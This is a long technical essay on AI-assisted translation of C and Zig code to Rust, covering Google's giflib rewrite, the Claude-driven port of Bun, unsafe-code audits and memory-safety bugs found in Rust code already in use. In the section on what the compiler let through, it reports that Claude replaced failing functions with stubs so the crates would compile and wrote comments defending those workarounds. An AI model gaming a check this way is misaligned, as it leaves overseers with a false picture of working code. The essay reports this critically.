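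A fuzzer that compared both versions' outputs should find this last bug almost at once. In the code Bai and Palit print, any two-byte text triggers it if the first byte is between 194 and 223 and the second isn't a valid continuation byte, which is true of about 9% of random pairs. They argue that ordinary fuzzers would have difficulty finding it because they have no built-in rules for UTF-8, which seems too pessimistic. They also tried Flourine, an older translator that checks its translations by differential fuzzing, and it detected only one of the 20 faulty functions. The other runs didn't finish, 14 of them because the fuzzer couldn't handle the function's argument types, so this result mostly reflects how hard it is to build a harness.

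In practice, the researchers' symbolic execution tool does not explore all paths, which is how they say the method can prove equivalence for all inputs. It ran 72% to 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the program and the model, before it finished or reached a three-hour limit. It also fixes every slice at 100 elements and replaces the results of other functions with unknowns. On the two libraries that Bai and Palit checked entirely by hand, the tool missed no bug that they could find, and about one in eight of its reports was a false alarm. The tool compares only results, so a Rust function can match its C original and still contain an unsafe block that breaks its contract for longer inputs.

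### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google has used AI translation and differential fuzzing together on giflib, a library in production use that reads and writes GIF images. According to the GIFLIB project, the library dates from 1989 and runs in web browsers, phones and game consoles. The project describes the code as mature, small and nearly free of dependencies, all of which make it easier to translate. The images giflib reads may come from strangers, and the security tracker of Debian, a Linux distribution, lists several buffer overflows in the library. Google rewrote giflib to reduce such vulnerabilities, according to its *Scaling Memory Safety*.

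Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave Google's Gemini model about 3,000 lines of C and asked for equivalent Rust, according to 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, a report in the Taiwanese press. They kept the library's original C function names so that existing programs could use the new version without changes. Gemini made the work much faster, but people had to correct its first output, particularly the pointer ownership and lifetimes and the code that exchanges data with C. Gemini then revised the code in rounds, while a test system compared its behaviour with the original's.

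giflib's old interface helps to explain the corrections. It gives callers a C struct with pointers to the colour table and the decoded images, and callers read these directly. If Rust code kept the images in a growable array and gave C its address, it would risk the same fault as in the `keys` test, but the dangling pointer would be in C, where neither the borrow checker nor Miri could detect it.

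To compare the two versions, the engineers decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both and required the images to match bit for bit. They also fuzzed for six days, completing 200 million runs. Miri could not have replaced this testing because, at 3,000 times the running time, the same fuzzing would take about 49 years on the same machines.

The fuzzing found two faults in the original C, an edge case in the decompression code and an out-of-bounds write. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write, which became CVE-2026-26740. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26740 giflib* (2026) dates the report to 18 March 2026. By then, according to 何, Google's production systems already ran the Rust version, so the flaw did not affect them. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* explains that the function `EGifGCBToExtension` overwrites an existing block of data without checking the block's size. The page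 lists the giflib packages in three Debian releases as vulnerable.

Earlier fuzzing had not prevented this. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019) reported an integer overflow and other faults found by fuzzing the library, and its harness was submitted to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. That harness decoded images, while the faulty function is in the part of giflib that writes them.

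Keeping the C interface leaves a condition that the Rust code can't check, as in wrapper (c) of the array sum. In giflib's C header, `EGifGCBToExtension` receives the address of the block but not its length. If an outside C program calls it directly with a block that is too small, the Rust version will write past the end of the block, just as the C version did.

The Rust version ran about as fast as the C. Google had been decoding images inside operating-system sandboxes, which limit what an attacker can do after taking over the decoder. It removed those sandboxes after switching to the Rust version, which made the slowest requests faster. However, there is no longer a sandbox to limit the damage from a mistake in the remaining unsafe code. Removing the sandboxes is easier to justify for Google, whose engineers can inspect the C code that calls the library, than for others who adopt the published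 version, giflib-rs. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations require ongoing human oversight.

### From tested inputs to all inputs

If a fraction *p* of real files made the two versions differ, the chance of seeing no difference in *n* files would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So if the final version matched on all 30 million files, and these were a random sample of the files that Google handles, differences probably affect fewer than one file in ten million. This is excellent evidence that users will see the right pictures.

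An attacker doesn't pick files at random, however, and needs only one input that overflows a buffer. The calculation does not rule out one such input in 10^20. Fuzzing deliberately searches odd inputs, but its results don't yield a similar bound, and heavily fuzzed programs still contain bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Over six months, a fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and an AI bug-finding system found 45, with an overlap of 25%. In a separate experiment, the overlap was about 60%. In both cases, each tool missed many flaws that the other could find.

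In a Rust translation, only the unsafe code and the safe code it relies on still need tests for memory bugs. In the rest of giflib's translation, a rare input that the fuzzer misses can produce a wrong picture or a crash, but it can't corrupt memory.

Testing comes close to proving that some unsafe blocks are sound. The function `split_at_mut` depends on two numbers, the length of the slice and the split point. There are only 45 combinations for lengths up to eight, and Miri can test them all quickly. The faulty version described earlier, with `len` in place of `len - mid`, fails on every combination where the split point isn't zero. The function treats long and short slices the same way, so a reviewer needs only a short argument to extend the result to all lengths.

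Testing is much weaker when a contract depends on what the program did earlier. Suppose a library has ten functions, and a pointer it returned becomes invalid after certain calls. There are 100 million possible sequences of eight calls, before counting different arguments, and the fault may appear only after a ninth. Code with shared pointers, callbacks and several threads often has contracts of this kind, and it is also where the translators described earlier left most of their raw pointers. Such code still needs checking after a clean test run, because only a proof or a careful argument about every sequence can show that the contract holds.

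## A large case: Bun's translation from Zig to Rust

Bun has many contracts that depend on what the program did earlier. It is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Jarred Sumner began writing it in Zig in 2021. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which finds and frees unused memory automatically, while Zig, like C, leaves that job to the programmer. Bun's native code has to work with both systems. It often calls the user's JavaScript functions in the middle of an operation, and these may change or free the data it is working on.

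Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acquired Bun in December 2025. It said the aim was to speed up Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs on Bun. The fullest account of the translation is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, whose model did the translating, and so has an interest in the result. But Bun is open source, so outsiders have been able to check parts of the account against the code.

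### The bugs behind the translation

Sumner lists bugs that the team fixed in 1.3.14, the last version written in Zig. In several of them, JavaScript code that Bun called changed data that Bun was still using. Bun's HTTP/2 code kept pointers into a table of open streams while it called a user's function. If that function started another request, the table could grow and move, and the pointers then led to freed memory. The `keys` test in the previous section has the same fault, except that here the table grows during a call to the user's code. In another case, a JavaScript callback changed a network socket's state while Bun was looping over outgoing messages, and Bun wrote past the end of a buffer. The CSS parser freed some memory twice. Many of the other bugs were memory leaks.

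The team already ran the test suite under AddressSanitizer on every commit and fuzzed Bun's interfaces around the clock. Sumner complains that these tools find a bug only after someone has written it, and that a style guide for handling memory depends on reviewers to enforce it. In safe Rust, the compiler would reject many of these mistakes, and Rust would free the memory that programmers forgot to free.

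According to a planning document in Bun's repository, quoted in the Rust forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, about 88 of 108 bugs were in Zig code, and 75 would not have compiled in a language with automatic clean-up and a borrow checker. About 14 were in C++ code, mostly of kinds that the document predicts would persist in any language. The estimate of 75 assumes that the borrow checker can check the pointers involved, so it depends on how much of the new code would be safe Rust.

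### Eleven days in May

Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would take a small team a year, during which other work on it would stop. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, but its test suite was in TypeScript, so the same tests could check a version in any language. Sumner chose a faithful port, with the same architecture and nearly the same code line by line, and planned to make it more like ordinary Rust after the first release. This made the translation easier to compare with the original but kept Zig's way of handling pointers.

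Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and began by discussing with it for three hours how Zig patterns should map to Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, `PORTING.md`. Agents then went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and proposed a Rust lifetime for the difficult fields. Two other agents looked for faults in each proposal, and the results went into a table, `LIFETIMES.tsv`. The aim was to work out in advance what owns each piece of memory, which C-style code does not state. Sumner read both files.

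After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. Within minutes they were undoing each other's work with Git commands that affect the whole project. Sumner banned those commands and any slow ones, including the compiler, so the code was not compiled as it was written. About 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, 16 in each of four copies of the project, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

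One agent wrote each piece, at least two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to look for reasons the code would fail. Sumner says that a model that has just written code is biased towards getting it accepted, much as a person is.

The Zig code compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust code into about 100 packages, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Sorting out which crate depended on which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. A script ran the compiler on each crate and grouped the errors by file, and agents fixed them and reviewed the fixes in parallel.

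When the translated program first ran, even `bun --version` panicked. Two days after the first run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026, every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged the code into Bun's main branch. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. At Anthropic's public prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000.

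The speed of the translation surprised many of Bun's users. On 5 May, Sumner commented that there was a very high chance all the code would be thrown out (heise, *AI Porting*). Four days later, he announced that the code passed 99.8% of the existing tests (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*).

### What the compiler let through

Compiler errors made a good work queue because each one identified a file and a line, but they were a poor measure of progress. When Sumner asked for all the crates to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, as the model in Intel's experiment did. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and reports that Claude stopped doing both within a few hours.

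A harder case involved closing a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. Bun asks libuv, a C library for input and output, to close it. In simplified form, the translated code did this:

```rust
fn close_pipe(mut pipe: Box<Pipe>) {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);   // asks libuv to close the pipe
}                                // Rust frees the pipe here

fn on_pipe_close(pipe: *mut Pipe) {
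    // libuv calls this later; it frees the pipe
}
```

A `Box` is a pointer that owns its memory, so Rust frees the memory when the box goes out of scope. The fault develops in this order:

1. `close` passes libuv the pipe's address and returns at once. libuv does the actual closing on the next turn of Bun's event loop, the cycle in which the program handles waiting events.
2. The function ends, `pipe` goes out of scope, and Rust frees its memory.
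3. On the next turn, libuv uses the address it kept. This is a use-after-free.
4. libuv calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the same memory again. This is a double free.

The borrow checker can't detect this bug because libuv holds a raw address. The same sequence would have been correct in Zig, which frees nothing automatically, so only the callback would have freed the pipe. The translation probably created the bug through Rust's automatic clean-up, which was a main reason for choosing Rust.

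The code compiled, but one of the reviewing agents, which saw only the changed lines, worked out the sequence and reported it before the merge. The fix was to call `Box::leak`, which gives up ownership of the memory so that Rust never frees it automatically. Despite the function's name, the memory doesn't leak, because the callback still frees the pipe.

The code Sumner prints calls `close` without an unsafe block. `close` was a safe method, but it kept a raw pointer to something its caller could free, so its interface was unsound. The printed fix corrects only one caller. If `close` had taken ownership of the box, the compiler would have prevented this mistake in every caller.

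This bug supports half of the argument for human review. Catching it required reasoning about memory beyond what the compiler checked, but a second copy of the model did that reasoning. Sumner does not say how many such bugs the reviewers missed.

### PathString

The reviewers missed at least one unsound function, which outsiders found almost at once. Someone filed an issue in Bun's GitHub repository titled "codebase fails basic miri checks, allows for UB in safe rust" (UB means undefined behaviour). By 16 May, two days after the merge, users of the forum Hacker News were discussing it. Abhay's KB's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) and Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* both summarise the issue.

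The issue concerns `PathString`, a type that holds the text of a file path without owning it. In outline, it worked like this:

```rust
struct PathString { ptr: *const u8, len: usize }

impl PathString {
    fn init(bytes: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { ptr: bytes.as_ptr(), len: bytes.len() }
    }
    fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
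    }
}
```

The function `init` takes an ordinary reference, which the borrow checker tracks, and keeps only its address and length. From then on, the compiler has no record that the `PathString` depends on the original text. The function `slice` turns the address and length back into a reference. Its signature ties that reference to the `PathString`, when it should tie it to the text. The reproducer in the issue amounts to four lines of safe code:

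```rust
let name: Box<[u8]> = Box::new(*b"package.json");
let path = PathString::init(&name);
drop(name);                 // frees the text
let text = path.slice();    // refers to freed memory
```

Miri reports the last line as undefined behaviour, but only if a test contains such a sequence. The issue shows that safe code could misuse `PathString`, which makes the interface unsound, but it does not show that any part of Bun did so.

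Two agents had reviewed every line before the merge. They likely accepted this one partly because much of their job was to check that the Rust matched the Zig, and it did. A Zig programmer using this type also had to keep the text alive, but Zig has no safe functions whose signatures imply that this is unnecessary.

The proposed fix, pull request 30728, marked `init` as unsafe. This leaves the memory handling unchanged but makes the caller responsible for keeping the text alive as long as anyone uses the `PathString`. The four lines above no longer compile unless the programmer puts the call to `init` in an unsafe block. Reviewers must then check each of these blocks against the surrounding code. Such a repair can increase the number of unsafe blocks while making the program easier to review.

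A stronger fix would store a real reference:

```rust
struct PathString<'a> { bytes: &'a [u8] }
```

The lifetime `'a` tells the compiler that a `PathString` may not outlive the text it refers to, so the line `drop(name)` in the reproducer would cause a compiler error, and the type would need no unsafe code. But every structure that stores a `PathString` would then need a lifetime too, and a design inherited from Zig may store paths in places where the compiler can't confirm that the text lives long enough. Copying the text would also work but would use more memory. Either change would remove the contract, while the proposed fix relies on people or agents to check it by reading the callers.

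### The audit of 13,365 unsafe blocks

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit of the new code, and AI had written the audit too. It counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code, leaving about 4,000 unsafe.

The audit traces two-thirds of the `unsafe` blocks to performance, habits carried over from Zig, and the boundary with C and C++. It predicts that most of the blocks that came from Zig will be removed, while most of those at the foreign function interface will remain behind safe wrappers. The two most common patterns are objects that access themselves through raw pointers and code that turns a shared reference into a mutable one. The second pattern is another way a faithful port can add undefined behaviour, because Zig lets two pointers to the same object both change it, while Rust requires mutable references to be exclusive.

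The audit counted a block as removable only if safe code would then be unable to cause undefined behaviour in a release build. Wrappers that merely hid the problem and checks that run only in debug builds didn't qualify. For the largest patterns, two AI classifiers read the code separately and a third settled their disagreements. The figures for the smaller patterns are estimates, and according to the audit, its numbers are less reliable where the classifiers often disagreed. The total of 9,300 can be confirmed only as people or agents replace the blocks.

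The first of the eight steps in the audit's plan is to repair safe functions that are unsound, before trying to lower the count. The audit lists such functions, with sequences of calls that are supposed to trigger the faults, so `PathString` was one example of a wider problem.

The number of unsafe blocks also drew criticism. *slopcoding at 90k github stars* calls the translation mechanical and compares it with Deno, another JavaScript runtime, which has roughly 3,000 unsafe blocks in 450,000 lines of Rust. Bun has 13,000 in about a million lines, twice as many per line, and 56% of its files contain unsafe blocks, compared with 27% of Deno's. The audit replies in part that Deno keeps its bindings to the JavaScript engine in a separate project and writes much of its runtime in TypeScript, so the count leaves out much of its boundary with C++. That explains some of the gap, but by the audit's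 own estimate about 70% of Bun's unsafe code is unnecessary.

In July, Sumner reported about 13,000 uses of `unsafe` covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, which he rounded to 4%. He expected the number to fall, but it had fallen little since May. He also wrote that 78% of the blocks were a single line, either using a pointer that came from C++ or calling a C library. This is hard to reconcile with the audit's estimate that most blocks at the boundary with C and C++ will stay but only about 30% of all blocks will. Many of the single-line blocks probably have other causes. Even a one-line block can be hard to check. Checking the one in `slice` requires knowing when every caller frees its text.

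### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured how often Bun's unsafe blocks break their contracts, but a hypothetical error rate can show how hard it is to get all 13,365 blocks right. If each block is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected number of faulty blocks is 13,365 × *p*, and the chance that none is faulty is (1 − *p*)^13,365.

If one block in 1,000 is wrong, which would be careful work, Bun would contain about 13 faults, and the chance of having none would be under two in a million. For a 90% chance of none, *p* would have to be about one in 127,000. If the audit is right and only 4,000 blocks need to stay, the same error rate would give about four faults, and *p* would have to be about one in 38,000 for a 90% chance of none. Rewriting the removable blocks therefore helps, but ordinary care still wouldn't be enough to meet that target.

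Review changes the result more. If reviewers, human or not, caught 99% of the faults in the first case, the expected number of remaining faults would drop from 13 to 0.13, and the chance of having none would rise to 87%. A person spending five minutes on each of the 13,365 blocks would need over 1,100 hours, or about 28 working weeks, and a block like the one in `slice` would probably take longer than five minutes.

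The assumption of independence is wrong for Bun because all the agents followed the same porting guide. A mistake in the guide would be repeated wherever the code used the pattern it covered. Faults would come in groups, which makes a fault-free program somewhat more likely at a given average rate. It also means one discovery can lead to many repairs. The blocks also differ in difficulty, and many faults may be impossible for an attacker to reach. The calculation does not estimate how many bugs Bun has.

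### Old faults that now stop the program

After the merge, the team worked through rounds of hardening. Sumner merged the fourth on 25 May (2026, *Hardening*), with 73 changes to input checks, array bounds and lifetimes. Tests covered 55 of the changes, and all of those tests failed on the released version of Bun, which was still in Zig, so the translation did not introduce those weaknesses. By July the team had completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and added fuzzing for every parser in Bun. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed. The team was also running Miri on a growing part of the code.

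The translation introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the expression inside an `assert`, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of release builds. One such expression added a file to a list that Bun's development server needs. Release builds no longer added the file, so part of the server broke in those builds only.

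One regression began as a memory bug in the Zig code. Bun keeps long file names in a list that grows by adding blocks. An agent had set the block size to a placeholder of 64, with a comment that the right value would come later, while the Zig code used up to 2,048. The code compiled and passed the tests, but the placeholder cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

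Filling the list exposed a mistake that the port had copied from the Zig code, an index one place beyond the end of an array. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks, so the same mistake would have written outside the array if a project had ever reached the old limit. Rust keeps these checks in release builds, so the program panicked instead.

The switch to Rust is only partly responsible for this. Zig has a build mode with the same checks, and Bun already used it on Windows. Rust's check is harder to avoid, because a programmer has to write unsafe code to skip it. The crash was a new problem for users, but it was clearly better for security than an out-of-bounds write.

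Some old faults survived the translation. *Fix panic converting over-long Windows paths to UTF-16* (robobun, 2026), a change from an automated account that works on Bun, addresses a crash on very long Windows file paths. The program needed position 49,151 in a buffer of 49,150, as it had in an older bug report. Windows builds had bounds checks before and after the translation, so the program crashed in a controlled way both times.

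The test releases of the Rust version also had real memory faults. In June, robobun (2026) used a 20-line script to reproduce a crash on Linux in which several threads tried to read memory that Bun had already returned to the operating system. The program stopped here too, but this time because the operating system caught the access, which Rust had not prevented.

Sumner counts 128 bugs in version 1.3.14 that version 1.4.0 fixes, ranging from crashes to wrong colours in the help text. The best evidence that automatic clean-up helps comes from memory leaks. In the Zig version, each call to Bun's bundler from inside a running program leaked about 3 MB, and after 2,000 builds of a test project, the process used 6,745 MB. The Rust version levelled off at 609 MB. The team had attempted a fix in Zig but never merged it, because without automatic clean-up they weren't confident that it was right.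 Leaks count as safe in Rust, so this improves reliability more than security.

### Releases since July, and a flaw in linked C

Anthropic put the Rust version into wide use before its first stable release, and Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the Claude Code program. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

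Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August. Bun (2026) counts over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, but that period includes months of work on the Zig code, so the total is weak evidence of Rust's effect. Version 1.4.3 followed on 10 October with 166 more fixes (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). In November, a Japanese developer's log of moving two projects to 1.4 listed four things that broke (エンジニアノート, 2026, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ*). None was a memory bug; they included a missing method and a stricter parser for configuration files.

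The most serious vulnerability in this period was in code that the agents had not translated. Brotli is a compression format for web traffic, and Bun includes Google's C decoder for it. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun* (2026) reports that crafted data could make the decoder write past the end of a buffer. Bun 1.4.3 and earlier were vulnerable when they fetched a compressed web page from a hostile server. Node.js, the most widely used JavaScript runtime, had the same flaw, and researchers used it to run their own code on one version of Node.js. They had not done so on Bun, and there were no reports of real attacks.

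Bun fixed the flaw in version 1.4.4 by updating its copy of the decoder. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026), a notice from a company that runs its customers' tasks on Bun, cites this fix among the benefits of moving to 1.4.4. Writing the 13,365 unsafe blocks more carefully would not have prevented the flaw, because it was in the C code that they call. About 20% of Bun's own code is C++, and Bun also includes C and C++ libraries for encryption, databases and running JavaScript. Sumner intends to keep using such libraries.

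### Critics and defenders

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, blames the way Bun was built more than the language. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he describes a project that put speed first, and says the main problem was the quality of its code, which the Zig team regularly read. Sumner partly agrees. He writes that other Zig users don't have the bugs that Bun had, which he attributes to Bun's unusual mixture of garbage collection and manual memory management.

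*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) takes a middle position. It grants that Rust reports many mistakes at compile time that Zig reports only in tests, and that earlier feedback is better. But it adds that if Bun's problem was that nobody had written down its memory rules, thoroughly restructuring the Zig code might also have solved it, and nobody knows which would have cost less. Sumner had considered a version of this that used special pointer types in Zig, but rejected it because it would be more awkward to write than Rust and lack Rust's guarantees.

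Other critics object that a line-by-line port into unsafe Rust is no safer than the original. Sumner answers that the Zig code had no `unsafe` keyword to search for. Any line of Zig that handled a pointer might have been wrong, and no command could list the dangerous ones. Most of the hazards in the Rust version are old, but one search now finds 13,365 places marked `unsafe`, and the audit could sort them, estimate how many could be removed and plan the work.

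This reply holds as long as the functions not marked `unsafe` are sound. Before the fix to `PathString`, a search for `unsafe` would have found the block inside `slice` but none of the callers that could break it. After the fix, the search finds every call to `init`. The reply also covers only hazards inherited from the Zig code. The pipe that Rust freed too early and the casts to mutable references were not faults in the Zig code, or at least not undefined behaviour, so a faithful port can be less safe than the original until someone finds and fixes such faults.

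It is less clear who will do that work. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time Bun user, counted 15,800 commits from the robobun account in a month, compared with 790 from Sumner, and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. He quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". At more than 500 automated commits a day, people can't read every change to unsafe code, and most of the checking falls to the same kind of AI reviewer that caught the pipe bug but let `PathString` through.

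## Flaws found in Rust code already in use

The case for manual checking depends on people being good at reasoning about unsafe code. Experts have written and reviewed unsafe Rust in widely used software for years, and the flaws found since then show how reliable their reasoning has been.

### One near miss in Android

The most useful figures come from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which reports that by November 2025 Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in the roughly five million lines of Rust in Android, its phone operating system. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ over the years.

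About 4% of the Rust, or 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why there were far fewer, but points out that the compiler still checks most things inside an unsafe block, that reviewers can usually judge a block without reading the whole program, and that they give these blocks extra attention. Even so, changes to Rust code spend about 25% less time in review than changes to C++.

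The one vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for AVIF images. Its code wrote past the end of a buffer. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, contained the damage because it surrounds each large block of memory with guard pages, which no code may touch. An overflow that proceeds byte by byte hits a guard page before it reaches other data, and the program crashes. The crash helped Google find the bug, but the crash reports didn't show that an overflow was the cause, which delayed the diagnosis. Google fixed the bug before any public release included it.

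Human reviewers missed the overflow, and it was stopped by Scudo, a defence that works equally well for C. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, and Google is trying to make it mandatory. This is a reason to be cautious about removing other defences after a translation, such as the sandboxes Google removed from around giflib.

### Whether Android's rate applies to translations

The Rust rate is based on only one vulnerability, but chance alone can't explain the gap. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, finding one in five million lines is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, which is still 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

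A bigger problem is that Android's Rust differs from its C and C++. Google can count only the vulnerabilities that someone has found, and people have had much longer to search the C and C++. Android's Rust is also mostly new code designed in Rust, so its programmers could choose where to use unsafe code and arrange the surrounding types to keep each safety contract simple. A line-by-line translator keeps the pointers from a program whose programmers had no reason to do that.

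Bun's unsafe code also makes up about 4% of the program, or 27,000 lines. At Android's rate of one vulnerability per 200,000 unsafe lines, Bun would have about 0.14 vulnerabilities, so probably none. Yet unsound functions and at least one real memory fault were found within weeks of the merge. Android's figure counts only vulnerabilities, which some of these faults may not be, but they suggest that Bun's unsafe code is much worse than Android's.

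### A mistaken safety comment in the Linux kernel

In December 2025, the Linux kernel's developers issued the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel. The flaw was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that Android processes use to call one another. People had rewritten this driver from C by hand, so it is more like AI-translated code than most of Android's Rust is.

The developers' notice, which MITRE's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) reproduces, explains the fault. A process can ask Binder to tell it when an object in another process goes away, and the driver keeps these requests in the object's "death list". Each request has raw pointers to the requests before and after it. Removing one means making its neighbours point to each other, so two threads must never do this to the same requests at once. In outline, the code was:

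```rust
// Node::release, when the object goes away
let guard = node.lock();
let local = take(&mut node.death_list);   // move all requests to a local list
drop(guard);                              // give up the lock
for death in local { death.set_dead(); }

// elsewhere, in a thread that holds the lock
// SAFETY: the request is in this death list or in no list
unsafe { node.death_list.remove(request) };
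```

The full safety comment argued that a request never goes into the death list of any object except its own, and so must be "either in this death list or in no death list". The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because `release` moves the requests to a temporary list that belongs to no object. Suppose the list contains requests X, Y and Z:

1. Thread A, which is releasing the object, moves all three to its local list and gives up the lock.
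2. A takes X off the front and reads from it that Y comes next.
3. Thread B takes the lock and calls `remove` on Y. This changes the pointers in X and Z, and B may then free Y.
4. A moves on to Y, follows pointers that are no longer valid, and the kernel can crash.

The developers fixed this by making `release` take requests directly off the original list, and left the unsafe line unchanged. The fault therefore resembles Jung's `evil` method, in which safe code breaks a rule that unsafe code relies on. The safe and unsafe code involved are both in Binder's `node.rs`, so a reviewer who read the whole file could have found the fault, but only by thinking about what another thread might do between two particular lines.

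The block was faulty even though it had the kind of comment that Android's style guide requires. The comment made the mistake easy to identify afterwards because it records the exact step in the reasoning that failed. C has no equivalent convention.

OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10, which is high, although an attacker would already have to be able to run code on the device. The notice reports only crashes. If Google had counted this flaw as well as the one in CrabbyAVIF, the rate for Android's Rust code would have risen only to 0.4 per million lines, 2,500 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

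### Misplaced trust in the standard library

Nearly every Rust program uses the standard library, including translations that forbid unsafe code, and some of Rust's most experienced programmers maintain it. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers at FORGE Lab reported several memory bugs in the library, some of which safe code alone could trigger. They found the bugs with Hyenas, an AI system that scans code for vulnerabilities. Bae groups the bugs into three patterns, in which unsafe code wrongly relies on other code not to panic, on users' implementations to be correct, or on the underlying system.

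The danger of panics is easiest to see in a small function, which is an illustration and not one of FORGE's findings. It replaces a piece of text with the result of a function `f` that the caller supplies:

```rust
fn update(slot: &mut String, f: impl FnOnce(String) -> String) {
    unsafe {
        let old = std::ptr::read(slot);   // now two owners of one text
        let new = f(old);                 // may panic
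        std::ptr::write(slot, new);       // replaces the old owner
    }
}
```

If `f` returns normally, the last line restores the rule that every value has one owner. If `f` panics, Rust normally exits each function in turn and frees whatever its variables own. It frees the text once when leaving `f` and again when leaving the function that owns the original variable, which is a double free. A caller can cause this with one line of safe code, `update(&mut name, |old| panic!())`. Tests would miss the bug unless one of them made `f` panic.

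Translators could easily introduce this pattern. C has no panics, so a C function can safely leave its data half changed while it does something else. A faithful Rust version may keep the same order of steps, but a failed bounds check between them can cause a panic and start the clean-up while two variables own the same memory. A project can avoid this by setting the compiler to abort on panic, which stops the program without freeing anything. But a server that has to survive errors in individual requests may not be able to do this.

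An older standard library bug, CVE-2020-36323, occurred because unsafe code relied on a user's implementation to behave consistently. The function that joins pieces of text fetched each piece to measure it, reserved enough memory for the total, and then fetched each piece again to copy it. Callers could supply their own type of piece, with their own method for fetching the text. If that method returned a long text the first time and a short one the second, some of the reserved memory was never filled, but the program still treated it as text. Such a method would be unreasonable, but safe Rust allows it. The library could prevent this by checking the lengths again or by accepting only types that implement an unsafe trait.

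Rust code that calls an operating system or a C library relies on it to return correct results. For example, the code might ask the system to fill a buffer, then use the byte count the system returns as the length of the valid data. If a faulty driver reports more bytes than the buffer holds, Rust creates a slice that runs past the end, and safe code can then read other memory through it. Translated programs often make many such calls, and Miri is not much help with them because it runs little foreign code.

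Experts already knew about these mistakes. Bae had previously led work on Rudra, a tool that searches for them without a language model. Georgia Tech reports that Rudra scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory bugs, two of them in the standard library. Rudra, which dates from 2021, looked specifically for code that relies on panics not happening or on users' implementations being correct. Five years later, the standard library still had bugs of both kinds. Bae concludes that the familiar patterns "are still difficult", but that Rust's high standard is worth keeping.

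### Bugs in the compiler

AI systems have also searched for bugs in the Rust compiler, which translations without unsafe code rely on completely. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that rarely cause the failures automated tools detect. In one, the model tries to prove informally that a program is correct, and each step it can't prove may point to a bug.

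*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this method found several dozen flaws when applied to Rust's type checking. The most striking lets a five-line program in safe Rust read freed memory. The program borrows an element of a two-dimensional array, but while working out the element's position, it moves the inner array away and frees it. The borrow checker has missed this conflict since April 2019, and the bug was still open on 3 December.

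*What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes another flaw, reported in October 2026. A programmer can declare that a type may hold only data that lasts for the whole run of the program, but the compiler fails to enforce this when code assigns a short-lived reference to one of the type's fields. Clean-up code that runs when the value is destroyed can then save the reference somewhere permanent, and the program can use it after the data is gone. The Rust Project noted that exploiting this takes deliberately malicious clean-up code.

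Around 178 such holes remain open, according to Faisal. Like the cve-rs bug, the two described here require contrived code to trigger, so such holes hardly weaken the case for forbidding unsafe code in translations. They matter more to services that compile strangers' Rust code and treat the absence of `unsafe` as a security barrier.

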